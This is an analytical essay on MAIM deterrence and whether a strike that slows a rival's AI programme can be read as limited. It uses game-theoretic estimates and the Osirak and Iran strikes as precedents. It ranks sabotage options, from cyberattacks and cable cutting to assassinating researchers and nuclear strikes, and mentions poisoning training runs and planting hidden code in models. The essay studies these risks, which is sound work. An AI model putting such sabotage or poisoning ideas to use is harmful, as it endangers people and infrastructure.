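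Each of these assumptions is open to doubt. Copying has so far kept China within months of the United States, so a trailing government may believe it can stay close behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that there would be no single moment when a rival faced total defeat.

Even if a lead is compounding, that could be hard to see, because under hyperbolic growth the gap may widen sharply only near the end. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

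Delaney thinks the danger is greatest at intermediate speeds. China may notice a very fast AI takeoff too late to act, and a slow one may never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to notice and respond. Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about which speed is realistic. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that fully automated research might outrun any response within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

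Amadori and colleagues worry that uncertainty about superintelligence may clear up only after relations between the powers have broken down beyond repair. A government might then be least able to negotiate about AI leads just when it becomes convinced that they compound.

### Whether an attack would work

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made an early case against MAIM. They doubted the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They thought a threatened state might not stop, since halting its programme would be about as bad for it as having the programme destroyed. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other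 almost to the point of paranoia.

Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued that a victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible, and that retaliation would be less certain than under nuclear deterrence. They also questioned whether governments had enough strategic foresight to take such drastic measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need certain retaliation or attribution, because the threat is that a project will be disabled, no matter who disables it. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. In their view, security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax", and protecting a programme properly would take time and effort away from competing. They largely concede that poor intelligence is dangerous, but say that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

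The two sides are partly answering different questions. Destroying a national AI programme would require an enormous attack, but an attacker who only wants to slow it might be able to interrupt the most important work by hitting a few well-chosen sites or poisoning a training run.

But six months is a long delay to impose by destroying chips alone. Suppose the speed of research varies with the square root of computing power. To lose six months of progress over a year, the target would have to work at half speed, which means losing three-quarters of its computing power and replacing none of it during that year. That is closer to the campaign Mazarr considers impossible than to a single precise strike. A follower that relies heavily on copying would need to lose even more of its computing power.

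The method matters as well. Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables;
3. repeated assassinations of leading researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes;
5. tactical nuclear strikes;
6. high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would wreck electronics across the country.

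He thinks China becomes much less likely to act as the list goes on. States already routinely launch cyberattacks on each other, but they don't routinely launch missiles at a rival's civilian AI projects. The final item could set American AI back by years, but it would also be an attack on almost everything else that runs on electricity.

Cyberattacks could also make the United States hesitate to trust its own models with military work. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely say that it had. A bluff could delay the use of AI without damaging any chips, though the United States might not believe it.

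The United States and China would probably not find it equally hard to strike each other's data centres. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although sources count them differently. If these estimates are even roughly right, China would have to hit more targets to achieve the same effect. The United States would have fewer to hit, but it would be attacking a nuclear-armed state with strong reasons to defend them.

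Covert attacks seem feasible but unreliable, while attacks big enough to guarantee a six-month delay seem much harder to keep limited. Leaders might not believe this. A cyber command that promised a six-month delay at low risk could persuade its government to attack, even if the attack would actually delay the rival by six weeks and cause a crisis.

### How likely an attack is

Delaney gives the most explicit estimates. If the United States pursues superintelligence alone, he puts a 70% chance on China expecting to be left almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives his headline figure, a chance of about 25% that all three happen. The same estimates also give probabilities for three other outcomes.

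| Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China imposes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China imposes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

On these figures, the chance of a successful slowing strike is about 42%, much higher than the headline suggests. This does not directly contradict RAND, because RAND was assessing war while Delaney includes covert sabotage, and an American refusal to back down need not mean war. Still, few people would call 17% low.

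The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and the first depends on China becoming much more aware of advanced AI in the coming years. If the first estimate were only 20% and the others stayed the same, the chance of a successful strike would fall to 12%. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American escalation.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides but no numbers. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them careless about losing control of AI but also less inclined to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless.

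But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan could also make a strike more likely. Delaney observes that if the United States and China were already fighting there, attacks on AI infrastructure in the American homeland would seem less outlandish.

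A deliberate attack looks unlikely while officials remain as unsure as they now appear to be. That could change quickly, because evidence of fast, automated progress would convince them, and such progress would also leave them little time to think.

### When both sides hold the same belief

The belief that leads compound can push either side towards force. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. A lead that Washington regards as a safety margin could therefore convince Beijing that it has little time left to act. If Washington expects Beijing to think this way, it has a reason to act first.

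After a strike that slows its AI programme, how urgently the target needs to respond depends on the kind of growth it expects. If it expects steady exponential growth, it can take some time to repair the programme and negotiate. An expectation of explosive growth, which made the attacker unwilling to wait, also gives the target a reason to act soon, because a response that would restore the balance this month may be too weak a year from now.

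If both governments believe that a short delay could be fatal, the threat of escalation that Delaney describes can also prevent the first strike. An attacker that knows its target holds this belief should expect a violent response, and may decide that the risk is too great.

The most dangerous attacker may be one that believes AI leads compound and assumes its target does not. An American planner could conclude from China's public emphasis on adoption and gradual competition that Beijing would tolerate a six-month delay. But China's leaders might privately believe that leads compound, or the strike might convince them that they do.

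## Whether the target can read a slowing strike as limited

Suppose an attacker disables two data centres, kills nobody and announces that it wants only a six-month delay. The target has to decide whether this is a limited attack, and the word "limited" can mean at least three things:

- limited means: the attacker uses mild weapons, hits few sites and kills few people;
- limited aim: the attacker wants to delay the target's AI programme and nothing more;
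- limited effect: the target stands to lose only something it can afford to lose.

In ordinary disputes, the force used, the attacker's aim and the target's loss are usually all small or all large. A raid on a border post involves few soldiers and a narrow aim, and the other side loses only the post. But a single assassin can bring down a government, and two large armies can fight for years over a province that neither country needs.

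The target also learns about limits on means, aim and effect in different ways. It can see the means in photographs of the damage and lists of the dead, but it has to infer the aim from what the attacker's leaders say and do. It has to forecast the effect, and that forecast depends on whether the delay leads to lock-in, the point after which the target can no longer close the gap by its own efforts.

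Even the means of attack may be hard to see if it comes through a computer network. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that clandestine cyberattacks had already compromised it. Although a missile strike is more violent, the target can see what was hit. A government that finds malicious code in one training cluster can't be sure that the same attacker has left its nuclear command network alone.

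### Limits that both sides can recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described limited war as a form of bargaining in which the two sides need not speak. In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons and did not bomb bases in China, while the communist side largely left American bases in Japan alone. No treaty required these limits. Each side could see where the other was stopping and feared that going further might lead to a larger war.

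Schelling thought such limits hold best when they mark a difference of kind rather than degree. Everyone can recognise "no nuclear weapons", but people can argue about how many "only a few" allows. Rivers and borders make good limits for the same reason.

By this standard, an attacker could set some clear limits on a slowing strike, such as firing no missiles, killing no researchers and staying out of the networks that control nuclear weapons. But a six-month delay is a poor limit, because it differs only in degree from a delay of nine months or two years, and the target can't tell on the night of the attack how long the delay will be.

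Both sides already distinguish physical attacks from other hostile acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes destroying data centres as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that even sabotage has typically happened during wartime. A target might therefore take the first missile as the start of a war, however small the strike.

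Schelling also stressed that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. Someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to obey "Stop or I'll shoot". MAIM's escalation ladder makes this assurance harder to give. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use escalating sabotage to show that they are willing to go further, so even a mild strike comes with the threat of a worse one. If the rival then hardens its programme and dismisses demands for transparency and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a country that has just suffered an attack has good reason to harden its data centres, whatever its intentions.

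In Korea, the limits on means were also supported by a limit on what defeat could do. Korea mattered to both superpowers, but neither would have lost its independence by losing there. The effect of a slowing strike may not be limited in this way.

### The security dilemma after a strike

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even if nobody wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that its severity depends on whether attackers have an advantage over defenders and whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and both kinds of preparation look the same.

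If AI leads compound, a slowing strike comes close to this worst case. The side that gains a lead first keeps the benefit and adds to it, which rewards acting early. A state that is only frightened and one that seeks dominance would both want to slow a rival, and both would want better AI afterwards. So the target learns less about motives from the attacker's conduct than it would from seeing whether a neighbour builds fortresses or landing craft.

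If the target can catch up within a year or two by copying, it loses less by being struck first and can wait for better evidence. In AI, much of what Jervis called the advantage of offence therefore depends on the disputed premise that the delayed side cannot close the gap.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress and make their AI industries hard to cripple. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Resilience needs less trust, because it limits the effect of a strike whatever the attacker intends. If a strike destroys two data centres, a target with spare computing power and safe copies of its models can expect to lose little beyond the data centres themselves.

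### If the target is certain of lock-in

For a target that is certain of lock-in, limiting an attack's means and aims does not limit its effect. Suppose one attack levels dozens of buildings and kills hundreds of people, but the AI programme resumes within a week on other chips. Another silently corrupts a training run and delays the programme by six months. By ordinary measures the first attack is worse, but the target's leaders have more reason to fear the second, because they think it will leave their country permanently at the attacker's mercy.

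Restraint in the strike doesn't reassure the target much either. A state that sought dominance would also prefer a small, bloodless strike, since killing many people could start a war before it had pulled ahead. The target would need other evidence that the attacker's aim was limited, and even if the attacker's present leaders were sincere, later leaders might have different aims.

The claim has two qualifications. First, lock-in gives the attacker power over the target but doesn't guarantee that the attacker will use it, so its motive still matters. Second, a target that sees a strike as a mortal danger, and so cannot read it as limited, may still limit its response. It might answer with its own cyberattack because a nuclear war would destroy it sooner than a lost AI race would. Schelling attributed restraint in the Korean War to a similar fear of something worse.

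*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM can slow AI without escalation only if the parties share certain beliefs, in particular that pressing ahead brings a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. A target that shares the attacker's belief that leads compound would understand the attacker's fear, but would fear the attacker's new lead in the same way. A target that rejects this belief can more easily accept a six-month setback, though it may see the strike as an unprovoked attack on a civilian industry.

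### What a strike reveals about the attacker

A strike gives the target some evidence about the attacker's motive. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this evidence matters compared with the target's belief in lock-in.

Suppose that before the strike, the target sees a 30% chance that the attacker seeks dominance and a 70% chance that it is merely fearful. Suppose also that a state seeking dominance has a 60% chance of carrying out such a strike, and a fearful one has a 20% chance. Out of 100 possible attackers, 18 of the 30 that seek dominance would strike, as would 14 of the 70 that are fearful. So 18 of the 32 that strike seek dominance, and the target should raise its estimate from 30% to about 56%.

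Suppose that a state seeking dominance always exploits lock-in to subjugate its rival, and that a fearful one does so half the time. After the strike, the chance that the attacker would exploit lock-in is 56% plus half of the remaining 44%, or about 78%. The target's risk of subjugation is then about 70% if it thinks lock-in has a 90% chance of happening, and about 8% if it thinks the chance is 10%.

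| What the target believes about motive | Lock-in 10% likely | Lock-in 50% likely | Lock-in 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker is certainly just fearful | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 30% chance that it seeks dominance | 7% | 33% | 59% |
| 56% chance that it seeks dominance | 8% | 39% | 70% |
| It certainly seeks dominance | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The risk only doubles when the target moves from complete trust in the attacker's motives to complete distrust, but it rises ninefold when the target's belief in lock-in rises from 10% to 90%. A target that is sure the attacker is acting out of fear, but thinks lock-in is 90% likely, is therefore in over four times as much danger as one that is sure the attacker wants conquest but thinks lock-in is 10% likely.

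This result depends on the assumption that a fearful state would exploit lock-in half the time. If it would do so only 5% of the time, motive would matter more than lock-in, because at a 90% chance of lock-in the risk would be 4.5% with a fearful attacker and 90% with one seeking dominance. Over the range in the table, motive and lock-in matter equally if a fearful state would exploit lock-in about one time in nine. Half may be too high for a state whose institutions the target trusts. But the exploitation could come years later, under different leaders and during an ordinary dispute, so a cautious target would probably not choose a very low figure.

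The strike also changes how likely the target thinks lock-in is, and this can matter more than what the target learns about motive. Suppose the target thought lock-in was 20% likely before the strike and 60% likely after it. The risk then rises from 13% to about 47%. It would have risen to 39% even if the target had learned nothing about motive.

Limits on means can offset only a little of this. Suppose a merely fearful attacker keeps its strike small and bloodless 90% of the time, and one seeking dominance does so 70% of the time. Seeing such a strike then lowers the chance that the attacker seeks dominance from 56% to 50%. At 90% lock-in, the risk of subjugation falls from 70% to about 68%.

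Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift until states accept sabotage of a superintelligence project as self-preservation, but this would do little to calm a target that expected lock-in. If fearful states then struck with a probability of 50% instead of 20%, a strike would be weaker evidence of ambition, and the target would raise its estimate that the striker was ambitious from 30% to only 34%. If lock-in were 90% likely, the target's risk would still be about 60%.

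### Cases in which a limited reading may be reasonable

Few targets will be certain that a strike will leave the attacker permanently dominant, and some strikes make this much less likely than others. Five cases show how far a target could reasonably accept that a strike was limited.

#### The attacker is still behind

If the attacker is still behind after the strike, the target has not yet lost the race and can reasonably see the strike as limited at first. Whether that view stays reasonable depends on how fast the target's research continues. Suppose the target led by seven months and the strike destroyed half its chips without stopping its work. If its research then runs at about 71% of its former pace, its lead falls to 3.5 months after a year and disappears after two.

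The target would need evidence that it could rebuild its computing power well within those two years. It would also need to know that the attacker was really behind, which is difficult because the attacker may not have released its best models.

#### The delay is shorter than the target's lead

A single interruption that leaves the target's speed unchanged is easier to accept. If the target led by seven months and loses three, it still leads by four. The loss still matters, since the target may have wanted those months to make its AI safer, but the strike has not put the attacker ahead.

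The delay has to be shorter than the smallest lead the target might plausibly have had. If that lead is four months, a three-month delay would leave the target ahead, but a six-month delay would not. The target would also need to confirm that its models, data and staff had survived, and have some reason to expect no more strikes. A second three-month delay would put the attacker two months ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable among its open questions, and that is probably the most important of them for this case.

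#### Automated research is still far off

A strike that comes long before AI automates its own research gives the target time to recover. If the target can copy the attacker's advances, or if its stock of chips keeps growing, most of a six-month lag may be gone within two years. The target can then reasonably read the strike as limited, even if it believes that automated research will eventually produce an intelligence explosion.

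A strike's early timing helps the target only if the target catches up before the intelligence explosion. If both sides follow the same path and neither learns from the other, a strike that sets the target back six months makes it reach the explosion six months late, whether the strike came five years or five weeks beforehand. A lag that shrinks after repairs are complete would be evidence that the target is catching up.

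The target also has to estimate when automation will arrive, and informed people give very different dates. In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that agreed with him would have had two years to recover from a strike in late 2025 but would have only about one year after a strike today. Claude's rising share of Anthropic's research is also evidence that automation will come early.

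#### The attacker halts its own programme too

A matching halt gives the target the best grounds for reading a strike as limited, because it is evidence about the attacker's motive and can also make lock-in less likely. If a fearful attacker would halt its own programme half the time and one seeking dominance would do so only 5% of the time, seeing the halt would lower the target's estimate that the attacker seeks dominance from 56% to 11%. The risk of subjugation would then fall from 70% to 50% if lock-in were still 90% likely, and to about 11% if the halt also cut the chance of lock-in to 20%.

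The halt must cover chip installation as well as research. An attacker that stopped training models but kept installing chips could resume with much more computing power. The halt must also cover private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Washington paused a government project while American companies carried on, Beijing would probably not count this as a halt.

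The target would therefore want proof. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two tools that could help: ways of verifying where chips are, and inspections of data centres that use AI. An attacker that had prepared such inspections before it struck would be much easier to believe than one that offered to discuss them afterwards.

#### The target is unsure of the premises

A target that is unsure whether leads compound can read the strike as limited if it thinks lock-in is unlikely enough. With the 78% figure from the example, a government that will tolerate a 10% risk of subjugation can accept the strike if it puts the chance of lock-in below about 13%. For a government that will tolerate a 50% risk, the threshold is about 64%.

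The target could also put off the decision, because repairing data centres, copying the attacker's methods and protecting its nuclear forces all make sense whether or not leads compound. It would want to see whether the gap keeps shrinking, though under explosive growth the gap may look harmless until very late.

However, uncertain governments may not act on their average estimate. Brundage thinks intense competition could encourage them to assume the worst about a rival's progress and intentions. He also notes that the superpowers had a long time to learn to live with nuclear weapons, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Leaders could have very little time before a point of no return, or could believe that they do.

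### Osirak, 1981

Nobody has yet launched a slowing strike on an AI programme, but states have attacked nuclear programmes and called the attacks limited. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had bought the reactor from France and said it was only for science. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel was convinced that the reactor supported a secret weapons programme, and argued that it had to attack before the reactor was running because a later strike could cause a meltdown.

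Both the means and the stated aim of the raid were narrow. It succeeded by Israel's own justification, since it destroyed the reactor, but whether it achieved anything lasting is disputed. Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, contrasts the view that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good with the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter, who disputes that it was a success.

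Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route to a bomb, but it also led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Though grossly inefficient, that programme brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability within a decade.

If this is right, Iraq's leaders responded to the raid by pursuing the bomb more seriously than before, and in secret. Although Israel's aim was narrow, they did not treat the raid as a complaint about one reactor that they could settle by staying away from weapons. A strike on China's AI programme could similarly give China a reason to start racing to superintelligence, which it may not yet be doing.

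Iraq's failure to go to war with Israel is much weaker evidence, because Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no good way to retaliate. A nuclear-armed target would have more options, so how its leaders interpreted a strike would matter more.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025–26

On 22 June 2025, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025) transcribes the press conference that followed. Seven bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each, a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles, and all the weapons struck within 25 minutes. Hegseth said the operation's scope was "intentionally limited", that it had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people, and that it had nothing to do with regime change.

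In the same answer, he called American military capabilities "nearly unlimited". President Trump had already promised to meet any Iranian retaliation with far greater force. The stated aim also went beyond delaying the nuclear programme to destroying or severely degrading it, and Axios' *Trump administration says U.S. does not seek regime change in Iran* (2025) reported that American leaders wanted Iran to renounce it voluntarily.

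Iran's immediate military response was limited too. It attacked an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

#### How long the delay was

American estimates of the delay varied from the start. Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites. A leaked report from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon assessment in July put it at around two years.

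Before the June war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months, according to a later account, the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Afterwards they thought it would need about nine months to a year. The midpoints of these ranges are six months apart, the same length as the delay in many of the AI examples.

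In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year. A nuclear delay of this kind does not shrink just because time passes, because it measures how much work remains.

The attackers could not tell exactly what they had achieved. Inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Iran had still not told the IAEA what had become of the bombed sites or the material stored there. *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that by October the head of the agency saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, but was still worried about the uranium.

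Damage to research skills is harder to assess than damage to buildings. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thought Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". If an AI programme lost its leading researchers, the damage would be equally hard to assess, for its own government as well as for the attacker.

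#### What came after the limited strike

On 28 February 2026, about eight months after the June strikes, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Their opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump gave the nuclear programme as one reason for the war, though he had earlier said that its main sites were gone. Hegseth, in remarks published by the US Department of War, said this was not a "so-called regime-change war, but the regime sure did change".

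If Iranian leaders took the June strike as limited, they were right about its means, and perhaps about its aim, but badly wrong about what came next. The same president and defence secretary were in charge both times, so a change of American government doesn't explain what happened. This makes it much harder for any later attacker to convince a target that its aim is narrow.

The case does not show that the June statement was a lie. The 2026 war had other stated causes, including Iran's killing of protesters, and a president can sincerely want only one strike in June and change his mind by February. The delay also did not make the war possible, because the United States could already have attacked Iran on a large scale in 2025.

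The incomplete result created pressure to do more. By May 2026, American officials had considered sending ground troops to seize the uranium, which bombs probably couldn't reach. An attacker that slowed an AI programme might face the same pressure if the most important models or researchers had survived.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly finds that precise attacks may halt a nuclear programme temporarily but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A hidden AI programme would be especially hard to tolerate, because the attacker could no longer tell how close its rival was to automated research.

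### When the attacker grows stronger during the delay

The nuclear cases differ from AI because a bomb is a fairly fixed goal. If Iran builds one a year late, it works about as well as one built on time. An AI system that arrives six months late has to compete with whatever the attacker has built in the meantime. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the late system would have less than a third of the capability of the attacker's best system.

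The attackers' superiority over Iraq and Iran also did not depend on the delay. Israel did not become stronger because Iraq had lost a reactor. The closest thing to compounding was that one round of attacks made the next easier by damaging Iran's air defences. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and other officials said this damage had left Iran's nuclear sites less protected if it tried to build a bomb later.

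This effect could be much stronger in AI. While the target repairs its data centres, the attacker's improving models could find new flaws in the target's networks, so a second slowing strike might be easier than the first. The target may therefore have more to fear from later strikes than from this one, even if this one is limited.

An attacker that struck out of fear should become less afraid as it pulls ahead, and so have less reason to strike again. This could make a fearful attacker less dangerous for a time, but it does not protect the target from an attacker that wants dominance. It also gives the target a reason to stay weak, and few governments would accept being weak for long.

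Growth can also make a reasonable judgement out of date. Suppose the target estimates a 10% chance of lock-in just after the strike, accepts a risk of about 8% and starts rebuilding. Six months later the attacker's research is visibly accelerating, and the target raises its estimate to 40%. Its risk is now about 31%, although the attacker has done nothing hostile since the strike. The target's leaders might then treat the original strike as an act of conquest, and their response could surprise an attacker that thought the crisis was over.

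The target would learn little about the attacker's intentions from its good behaviour after the strike, because an attacker seeking dominance has as much reason as one acting out of fear to behave well until its lead is decisive.

A target could still provisionally treat the strike as limited, and decide in advance that another strike, a lag that keeps growing after repairs, or a sharp fall in the attacker's generation time would change its mind. It would then not have to choose immediately between war and trust. But it would have to detect these changes while it could still respond, and the attacker might be hiding its most important work in unreleased models.
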